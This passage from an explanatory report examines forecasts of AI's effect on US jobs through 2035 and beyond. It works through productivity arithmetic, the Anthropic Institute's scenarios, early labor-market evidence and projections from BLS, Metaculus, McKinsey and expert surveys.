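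Employers also have to adopt the technology, which took decades in some of the historical cases. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, says that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it". According to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The 18 percent is almost double the bureau's figure for August 2025, a jump so large that a change in the bureau's question probably explains part of it. Firms that use AI use it for only some tasks and only some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for 10 percent of the work it could affect, or 1.4 percent of all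 work.

If AI makes a product cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the effect on jobs depends on how much more. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If AI lets each worker produce 50 percent more and the price falls in proportion, by a third, sales must rise by 50 percent to keep the same number of workers employed.

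| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | 0% |
| 2 | +125% | +50% |

The same AI system could therefore shrink one occupation and expand another. Demand for telephone calls grew so fast in the 1920s that the number of operators rose while AT&T was automating their work. Fortune reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time. That can happen, but if each unit takes only a tenth of the former work, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep all the workers employed.

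Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs even in their own profession. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks about 10 people with AI could handle much of the analysis that the council did with roughly 35 staff. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the same council, said the AI tools he built in two federal offices helped to increase demand for economists. Furman's estimate is for a fixed amount of analysis, so it leaves out the added demand that Mulligan says came when analysis became easier to get.

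New tasks can also replace the ones that AI takes over. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as many from 1987 to 2017. This step is the hardest to forecast because nobody can list tasks that don't exist yet. A forecaster who goes through today's tasks one by one will find many that AI could remove and few that it could create, which makes job losses look more certain than they are.

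Finally, workers have to move into the occupations that have openings. Otherwise, an economy can have plenty of vacancies for electricians and still have many unemployed accountants. From 2010 to 2019, about 22 percent of unemployed Americans found a job in any given month. Among those who found work after leaving a management, professional, sales or office job, 19 percent took a job outside those occupations. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals.

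### Acemoglu's estimate as arithmetic

The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the early links of this chain together in 2024 to estimate AI's effect on productivity over ten years. In the published version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, finds that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total. The calculation rests on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics according to which a small cost saving on some tasks raises the economy's productivity by the size of the saving times those tasks' share of the economy:

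productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from ratings of what language models and the software around them could do, which put 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks within AI's reach. A study of computer vision suggested that employers could profitably automate about 23 percent of such tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Acemoglu then averaged the results of two early experiments, on writing and customer support, to get a 27 percent reduction in labor costs. Since labor is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The result is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

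Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the estimate to 1.3 percent. Doubling the exposed share, the profitable share and the labor saving together gives 5.3 percent, eight times the original. Each doubled value is within the range that reasonable people might choose, so people who agree on the method can still disagree widely about the result. The direction is much more certain, because multiplying positive numbers gives a positive number. Productivity rises as long as AI saves any money on any task people use it for.

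Later evidence has weakened the first input most. The ratings date from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long tasks. Korinek and colleagues treat 20 percent as the low end of what such ratings imply and 50 percent as near the high end. In late 2025, people were already using Claude for tasks worth 14 percent of the economy. The second input was always a rough substitute, because companies usually have to build and train a vision system for a particular use, whereas one language model can handle both contracts and code. But observed use has not exceeded this input, since people in mid-2026 still used AI for perhaps 10 percent of the work it could affect.

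The third input has held up better than one might expect. Korinek and colleagues use evidence from trials and early adopters to assume that AI cut the labor cost of the work it affected by 26 to 36 percent in 2026. An analysis of conversations with Claude estimates a saving of about 80 percent, but this is time saved on work people chose to bring to an AI system, and that work probably suits AI. Acemoglu argued that even 0.66 percent might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. METR's results differ between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment, which suggests his worry was sound, though AI has since mastered many tasks that were hard in 2024.

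Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out whole channels through which AI could raise productivity, including faster scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this omission and argues that faster research could double productivity growth if more fields came to rely on computing. It is less clear whether research would add much within ten years. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, better AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical steps still slow research and new ideas take decades to pay off in full. They consider this a lower bound because they left out the feedback by which research improves AI itself.

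Small productivity gains can come with large displacement. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the work in an office of 100 people and does it 5 percent more cheaply. The office's costs fall by only half a percent, but AI now does the work of ten people. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. The 0.66 percent productivity estimate is therefore not enough to conclude that few people will lose their jobs.

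### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues extend the chain to employment with three scenarios for the start of 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions. Anthropic sells AI systems and its chief executive has repeatedly warned of large job losses, so readers have reason to look closely at the assumptions. Acemoglu, Restrepo and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it.

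The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who make up 62 percent of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other group is everyone else, such as construction workers and home health aides. AI directly affects only cognitive workers. It does a growing share of cognitive tasks, either alone (automation) or by helping a worker (augmentation). As this share rises, employers need fewer cognitive workers, but the economy also becomes richer, which increases demand for workers in the other group.

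Each month, employers compare the number of cognitive workers they have with the number they want at the current wage. If they have too many, they first stop replacing people who quit, and lay off workers only if that is not enough. Unemployed people look for work in both cognitive and other occupations, but their search is much less effective outside the group they came from. The wage for cognitive work also falls toward the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job, closing half of the remaining gap each year. Unemployment rises when workers leave cognitive occupations faster than other occupations hire them.

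| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
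| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment, since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

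The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, but its effects come about four years sooner. AI does 4 percent of all work, compared with 4.6 percent in his estimate, and productivity rises by 0.7 percent. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows by 5.4 percent in the year before 2030, faster than in any year of the 1990s boom, and unemployment is still lower than in many ordinary years. The extreme scenario has no precedent. The economy grows by 15 percent a year, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive all of the gain. According to Anthropic, some reviewers thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible.

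### Which directions the model can support

In all three scenarios, GDP rises, cognitive employment falls and other employment grows. Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios disagree about "size and speed". This looks like strong support for a directional projection, but the assumptions decide much of it in advance. To a first approximation, the growth of employment in other occupations, which has to come from cognitive ones, is

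A × [(1 − n) × u + (1 − σ) × (1 − u) × g]

where A is the share of all work done with AI, u is the share of that work AI does outright, n is the number of new tasks for each automated one, and g is the productivity gain on a logarithmic scale. The symbol σ plays the role of the elasticity of demand: it is the percentage by which employers use more of a task when it becomes 1 percent cheaper. The first term is work lost to automation minus new tasks. The second is labor saved where AI only assists, after allowing for the extra work that lower costs bring in.

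In the substantial scenario, A is 0.12, u is 0.75, n is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and g is 0.45, so other occupations have to grow by about 7.4 percent. Those occupations employ fewer people than the cognitive group, so this growth equals only about 4.5 percent of cognitive jobs. In the full simulation, cognitive jobs fall by less, 3.9 percent by 2030, partly because some workers have yet to move.

If n were 1, the first term would vanish and the direction would depend only on σ. Cognitive employment would fall if σ were below 1 and grow if σ were above 1. New tasks did keep pace with automation for four decades after 1947, and published estimates of σ lie on both sides of 1, so some of Anthropic's reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Faster AI would make any fall in cognitive employment larger, but whether employment falls depends on new tasks and demand.

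The same limitation affects a survey that Korinek and colleagues ran in August 2026. They asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, then ran the model on the answers of those who completed every question. In the middle half of the results, cognitive employment fell by 1 to 9 percent and GDP rose by 3 to 19 percent. Respondents disagreed about nearly every input, but their answers produced the same direction of change because the model held σ and the creation of new tasks fixed.

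A forecaster who is exactly right about AI could still get the direction of average pay wrong, because in the model it also depends on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centers. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, which leaves less for workers. The main results assume that a 1 percent rise in what capital earns increases the amount of capital by 3 percent. In the extreme scenario, average pay is then 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If the increase is 1 percent instead, average pay is 9.2 percent lower, and if capital is unlimited, it is 30 percent higher. In the substantial scenario, the same change in assumptions moves average pay from a 1.6 percent loss to a 5.6 percent gain.

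How quickly pay adjusts decides whether cognitive workers lose jobs or income. The next table shows the extreme scenario under different assumptions.

| Share of the gap that cognitive pay closes each year | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Cognitive employment | Unemployment, cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% |
| Half | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% |

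With fully flexible pay, employment in 2030 would hardly have changed, but pay would have fallen by two-fifths. Someone who looks only at employment projections can therefore underestimate the harm from AI, even when the projections are accurate.

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they cover only cognitive tasks and leave out rapid progress in robotics. That simplification is defensible over three and a half years but not over 15, because the model's adjustment depends on former office workers finding jobs as electricians or nurses. Capable robots would reduce demand for workers in some of those jobs too, and could reverse the large pay increases the model projects for manual work. The model also leaves out recessions and the loss of spending when many people lose their jobs at once. Its results are therefore conditional claims about 2030, and extending them to 2035 would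 require assumptions about robots that Korinek and colleagues chose not to make.

### Ten years of retirements, quits and hiring

Employers can cut far more jobs without layoffs over a decade than in a single year. If 3 percent of an occupation's workers retire or leave each year and nobody replaces them, 74 percent (0.97¹⁰) remain after ten years. That 26 percent decline is the same as the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for data entry clerks by 2035. The bureau's projected 13 percent fall in bank tellers would require a net loss of only 1.4 percent a year.

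When employers shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, most of the adjustment falls on people who are never hired. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and 3 percent leave each year. If employers replace everyone who leaves, they hire 300 people over ten years. If they replace only half, employment falls by 14 percent, but hiring falls by more than half, to about 140 people. For a student choosing a career, the number of people an occupation will hire therefore matters more than the number it will employ. Someone aged 55 who already has the job may notice little change.

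Cutting entry-level hiring also reduces the supply of experienced workers years later. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asks where future senior leaders will come from if junior roles disappear, according to EconoTimes. Workers whom employers decline to hire in 2026 would have had ten years of experience by 2036. Employers who expect AI to do senior work by then may not care, but if AI progresses more slowly than they expect, they will be short of experienced people and unable to fix the shortage quickly by hiring.

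Attrition can only partly take the place of layoffs, because people quit less when other jobs are hard to find. In Korinek and colleagues' model, which they fit to US data from 2001 to 2019, about 55 percent of quits rise and fall with the chance of finding new work. If that chance halves, quits fall by a little over a quarter. If departures of 3 percent a year fell by the same proportion, they would drop to about 2.2 percent, and attrition alone would shrink the occupation by 20 percent over the decade instead of 26. Retirements probably respond less, so an occupation with many older workers can shrink more predictably.

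The model's cognitive workers quit at 0.63 percent a month, or about 7 percent a year. Employment falls much more slowly than that in the substantial scenario, so employers could make nearly all the reductions by leaving vacancies unfilled. In the extreme scenario, employment falls by 21.5 percent, mostly after 2027. Spread over two years, that is 11 percent a year, which is more than quits can cover, so employers turn to layoffs. The same fall spread evenly over ten years would be 2.4 percent a year, which quits could cover, so the need for layoffs depends on the speed of the fall as well as its size.

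Unemployment can still rise without layoffs, though. Someone who quits an accounting job and looks for another will search for longer if employers aren't replacing accountants who leave. This is why unemployment among cognitive workers rises to 4.5 percent in the substantial scenario even though employers could manage with few layoffs.

### After a layoff

Workers who lose a job usually earn less long after they find a new one. Korinek and colleagues cite research in which displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10 to 20 percent less than before, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s. Years later, they still earned about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs.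 This estimate is higher partly because it covers total earnings, including any time without work, and partly because people with many years at one employer have the most to lose.

The Anthropic Institute's model leaves this cost out by assuming that displaced workers who move to another group immediately earn that group's full wage. In the extreme scenario, an accountant who becomes an electrician gets an experienced electrician's pay on the first day. The scenarios can show how many people would have to move, but they understate what moving would cost each of them.

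Retraining can recover part of the loss. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) estimated that a year of community college raised the long-term earnings of displaced workers in Washington State by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. The gains from technical, mathematics and science courses were about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while other courses brought little or nothing. For someone whose earnings had fallen by 25 percent, a gain of 9 percent would make up roughly a quarter of the loss, before counting the cost of a year in school.

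These results may not carry over directly to AI. The workers chose whether to enroll, so those who did may have been more likely to succeed anyway. There were also too few of them to flood the market with their new skills, as millions of office workers training for the same trades could. And technical courses may not keep their advantage, since programming and data analysis are among the tasks AI does best. On the other hand, if pay outside cognitive work rose by anything like the extreme scenario's 34 percent, retraining for a manual trade would pay far better than it did in Washington State. Age matters too, since a 30-year-old has decades to recover the cost of retraining, while a 60-year-old has only a few years.

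### What US data show by late 2026

The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. Employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer people, and hardly changed pay. The declines were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. We would expect this pattern from the attrition arithmetic in the early years of a gradual reduction.

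The comparison controls for events that affect a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, and the result holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies or jobs that people can do remotely. It is still a correlation, because something other than AI may have reduced demand for young people in the same occupations across many firms. The 16 percent is also a relative figure, so part of it could reflect growth in less exposed jobs.

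Official job counts point the same way, but weakly. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI* reports on 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent from May 2024 to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. The number of customer service representatives fell 4.8 percent, or about 130,000. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers grew with the healthcare industry, the overall decline was 1.6 percent. But leaving out an exposed occupation because it grew makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Medical secretaries are an example of rising demand outweighing any effect of AI.

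Studies of the whole labor market have found little effect of AI on jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has repeatedly compared changes in the mix of occupations with measures of AI exposure and use. Its researchers reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk, but they found a broadly stable labor market. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was widespread. The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes.

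Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that many people consider most vulnerable. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase. This is strong evidence against the wave of graduate unemployment that some business leaders had predicted for that summer.

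These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that young people in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all workers. If their employment fell by 16 percent and none of them found other work, total employment would fall by about half a percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. If most of them took jobs in other occupations, as young women did after their cities switched to dial telephones, neither unemployment nor total employment would change much. The payroll study measures jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measure whether graduates have any job. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant would not count as unemployed.

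The findings on pay conflict more. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came through jobs, not pay. Both results cannot be the general rule, but they might hold for different people, since the slowdown in pay was concentrated among low earners and the loss of jobs among the young. The results imply different degrees of wage flexibility, the assumption that determines whether the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario brings mass unemployment or large pay cuts.

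The state of the economy makes AI's effect on jobs harder to identify. Weak hiring hurts newcomers first whether or not AI is involved, and a recovery can hide losses that AI is causing. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) described a labor market recovery regaining momentum after a pause of a few months. If employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI keeps falling while hiring picks up elsewhere, the case that AI is responsible will be much stronger.

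Even within Anthropic, people interpret the present differently. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and suggested in June 2026 that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A month later, Fortune reported that the company's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect on American workers so far. Both could be right, since Amodei's warning covers the years to 2030 and McCrory was describing effects up to 2026. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and hardly diverge before the end of 2027, so a labor market that has changed little by late 2026 is compatible with all of them. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity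 gains are growing, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

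## What do current projections say about jobs in 2035 and after?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that the United States will have 3.5 percent more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, while users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expect about 2 percent fewer. Different expectations about AI explain only part of this gap. The two groups also make different assumptions about the rest of the economy, and BLS largely sets its projection of total employment before it considers AI.

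### BLS: from the population to 800 occupations

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of jobs would rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That would be an increase of about 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. The bureau's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes six steps for making the projections, with later steps using the results of earlier ones.

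The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimates how many people will be available to work. It multiplies the Census Bureau's projected population of each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the group's projected participation rate. To project a rate p, BLS fits a straight line to past values of ln(p / (1 − p)) and extends it, which keeps p between 0 and 100 percent however far the line is extended. BLS projects that the overall rate will fall from 62.4 percent in 2025 to 61.1 percent in 2035, but that population growth will still raise the labor force by 3.2 percent, from 170.8 million to 176.3 million people. Because BLS assumes full employment, its projected job growth has to be close to 3.2 percent.

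In the second step, analysts use a commercial model of the US economy to estimate total output. They then divide this output into the products that households, businesses, governments and foreign customers will buy, and use input-output tables to work out what each industry must produce. For example, someone who buys a car also creates demand for steel. They use each industry's output, wages, prices and past technological trend to estimate how many workers it will need. Finally, they divide the jobs in about 300 industries among about 800 occupations.

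AI could affect this chain by speeding up productivity growth in particular industries, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no data on how those gains would differ between industries and says adjusting for them would be "highly speculative". Its analysts therefore account for AI's effect on particular occupations mainly in the last step, by changing an occupation's share of an industry's jobs when they find convincing evidence.

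Suppose an industry grows from 1 million jobs to 1.1 million, while the share held by clerks falls from 10 to 8 percent. The number of clerks drops from 100,000 to 88,000. Since the shares add up to 100 percent, other occupations in the industry gain whatever share the clerks lose. Changing the shares can move jobs between occupations but cannot by itself reduce the total.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 13.3 percent in healthcare support jobs and 8 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians. These two groups account for almost a third of all projected new jobs. Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent, the most of any major group. The bureau also projects that sales jobs will fall by 1.4 percent and production jobs by 0.4 percent. Computer and mathematical jobs are projected to grow by 7.3 percent, largely because the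 bureau expects digital tools and AI to keep spreading. Utilities are projected to be the fastest-growing sector, partly because AI raises demand for electricity, but they add only 58,800 jobs.

Alongside these projections, the bureau published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sort occupations into four levels of exposure. Three of the five underlying sources rate what AI could do, assuming technology from mid-2023 or earlier, and the other two use records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau says that a category is not a forecast of growth or decline, though someone choosing a career could easily take "very high" exposure as a warning of job losses.

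### Metaculus: a small expected fall and a wide range

On December 5, 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that US employment would be 2.2 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025. The middle half of the combined distribution ran from a fall of 11.3 percent to a rise of 4.5 percent. The median combines forecasts from 61 people and gives recent ones more weight. Anyone can contribute, and five professional forecasters with strong records also take part.

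Interpolating between these values gives about a 58 percent chance that employment falls and about a 29 percent chance that it grows by at least the 3.5 percent that BLS projects. The forecasters are therefore far from sure of the direction. Their median is a decline, but the BLS figure still lies within the middle half of their distribution.

Their forecasts for particular occupations differ more:

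| Occupation | Median change, 2025 to 2035 | Middle half | Forecasters | Median in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 | −8.1% |
| Financial specialists | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% | 48 | −2.8% |
| Services sales representatives | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% | 45 | −7.9% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% | 53 | −9.0% |
| School teachers | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% | 48 | −3.5% |
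| Construction workers | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% | 48 | +4.7% |
| Engineers | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% | 52 | +1.6% |
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 | +10.6% |

Of the 15 occupations on the site, only registered nurses have a forecast range whose middle half lies entirely on one side of zero change in employment. For software developers, interpolation gives about a two-thirds chance that employment will decline.

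Some of these forecasts have changed quickly. When Metaculus reported its first round in 2026, it expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2 percent. By December, the three occupations with the worst forecasts were expected to shrink by an average of 9.6 percent. Between June and December, the median forecast for restaurant servers went from growth of 8.2 percent to a decline of 1.8 percent, and the forecast for construction workers also went from growth to decline. Many new forecasters joined over those months, so the change may reflect who was answering as much as any new evidence. Either way, the growth forecast in June was a weak reason to choose construction work.

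Metaculus also asks how employment would change if AI benchmarks stagnated, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. The median answer from 48 forecasters is growth of 0.7 percent. This is 2.9 percentage points above the main forecast, which suggests that the forecasters expect further AI progress to reduce employment. It is also 2.8 points below the BLS projection, so about half of the gap between Metaculus and BLS would remain even if AI stopped improving.

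Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a baseline with little or no AI, and uses the gap between that projection and its own forecasts as evidence that AI drives the forecasts. Forecasts on its own conditional question suggest that this overstates AI's role. Existing AI could still reduce employment as more companies adopt it, and forecasters may doubt the BLS assumption of full employment. The comparison between the two Metaculus questions is rough because they had different numbers of forecasters.

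The number of people employed also doesn't capture all of the expected change. Metaculus forecasters expect the average workweek to shorten by about two hours by 2035. That is roughly 5 percent of a 38-hour week, so it would reduce total work by more than the projected fall in employment would. The forecasters also expect unemployment among new graduates to reach 10.5 percent, nearly double its 2025 level.

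Metaculus has a good record on resolved questions, but most of those covered much shorter periods. Its professional forecasters also disagree. In the first round, Ľuboš Saloky expected employment to fall by about 11 percent by 2035, while Patrick Molgaard argued that displacement could be slow. Molgaard's example was photographic processing, where jobs took five years to halve even though digital cameras had made most of the work unnecessary.

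### McKinsey: more jobs, and 11 million people changing occupation

*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates how many workers US employers will need over the next decade. In its base case, automation removes demand for about 36 million jobs, while economic growth and the AI industry create demand for more than 40 million. The net gain of about 4 million would be roughly 2.5 percent of current employment.

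This gain is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If automation removed 40 million jobs instead of 36 million, an error of 11 percent, nearly all of the gain would disappear. The new jobs include some that nobody can describe yet, because Ramírez and colleagues expect AI to create new occupations, as earlier technologies did. That expectation is reasonable but hard to quantify.

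Rising demand for workers also doesn't guarantee rising employment. Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey expect the United States to have fewer workers in 2035 because its population is aging, whereas BLS projects a labor force 3.2 percent larger. If McKinsey is right about both workers and demand, many jobs could stay vacant, and employment could fall even as employers try to hire more people.

The report estimates that about 11 million people in shrinking occupations, or 7 percent of employees, may need to switch occupations. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much automation reduces their demand for labor. Most other changes would happen within occupations.

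Workers in declining jobs may find it difficult to move into growing ones. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lower two-fifths of the pay scale, mostly in office support, retail and sales, and transportation. About 60 percent of the growing employment is in the upper two-fifths, especially in healthcare, construction and management. Roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, while almost half would face large skill gaps, lower pay or additional credential requirements. A net gain in jobs might not help an office clerk who cannot afford two years of training to become a medical technician.

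### Britain: how a definition turns 12 percent growth into 25-fold growth

*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio, 2026) projects that UK jobs "directly involving AI activities" will rise from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million in 2035. Such projections depend heavily on what counts as an AI job. The government supported and published the research but does not endorse its findings.

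Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio start from an existing projection of UK employment that makes no specific allowance for recent AI. They use job advertisements to identify occupations in which employers ask for AI skills. This broad group is projected to employ 9.7 million people in 2035, including many secondary school teachers and financial managers. To estimate how many of them will work directly with AI, they use AI's share of patents, which they project to rise from 5.2 to 20.3 percent. They assume that industries adopt AI technologies five years after inventors develop them.

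The narrow count grows about 25-fold, but employment in the broad group grows by only 12.4 percent, or about 1.1 million jobs. At least 2.7 million of the 3.9 million jobs must therefore be existing jobs that begin to involve AI. A teacher who starts using AI to plan lessons could move into the count without anyone hiring another teacher. The projection provides a lot of information about which skills workers may need, but very little about whether AI will create jobs.

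The starting figure is also uncertain because it depends on how often job advertisements mention AI. It probably misses people who use AI in jobs not advertised as AI-related. A higher count for 2024 would make the growth look much smaller. Like METR's time horizons, the patent data show no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio call the approach experimental.

Employers still hire for shrinking occupations in these projections. In the scenario that Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio prefer, administrative occupations lose about 200,000 jobs, but employers need to fill about 1.5 million openings as people leave.

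### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed survey of expert opinion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected usable answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were split about evenly between industry and policy. Participants took eight hours on average and explained their reasoning, so their answers are more considered than those in most surveys. However, only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey, and adjusting for experience and location cannot correct for every difference between them and the rest.

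Participants considered three levels of AI capability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

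A capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, whether or not employers had adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 percent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

The next table gives the economists' median forecasts, first with no scenario assumed and then for a world in which rapid progress happens.

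| | 2030, no scenario | 2030, rapid | 2050, no scenario | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor's share of output | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

These economists expect AI to reduce labor force participation much more than it raises unemployment. People who stop looking for work count as outside the labor force, so a monthly unemployment rate of 6 percent could leave out most of the change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that even without rapid AI, the economists expect a participation rate of 58.3 percent in 2050, well below the 62.2 percent that the Congressional Budget Office projects.

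The other groups also expect lower participation if AI advances rapidly. Their median forecasts for 2050 are 54 percent among AI experts, 54.6 percent among superforecasters and 57.7 percent among the public. AI experts differ from economists more on growth than on participation, and they expect growth of 5.3 percent a year in the rapid scenario.

The economists' range of 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation in 2050 understates the uncertainty. It runs from the median of their 10th-percentile forecasts to the median of their 90th-percentile forecasts, which hides much of their disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute pooled their individual distributions, the range widened to 44.8 to 64.7 percent. Unlike the narrower range, the pooled one extends above the early 2025 rate of 62.6 percent, so it gives more than a one-in-ten chance that participation rises despite rapid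 AI progress, though a fall is still more likely.

Economists expect rapid AI progress to affect manual work too, since the scenario includes capable robots. In that scenario, they forecast that blue-collar jobs would fall from 13 percent of the labor force in 2025 to 8 percent in 2050, care and service jobs would rise from 46 to 57 percent, and white-collar jobs would stay at about 20 or 21 percent. When they ranked occupations for 2030, most expected personal care and health jobs to grow and clerk and assembler jobs to decline. Their expectations had no visible relationship with a standard measure of AI exposure.

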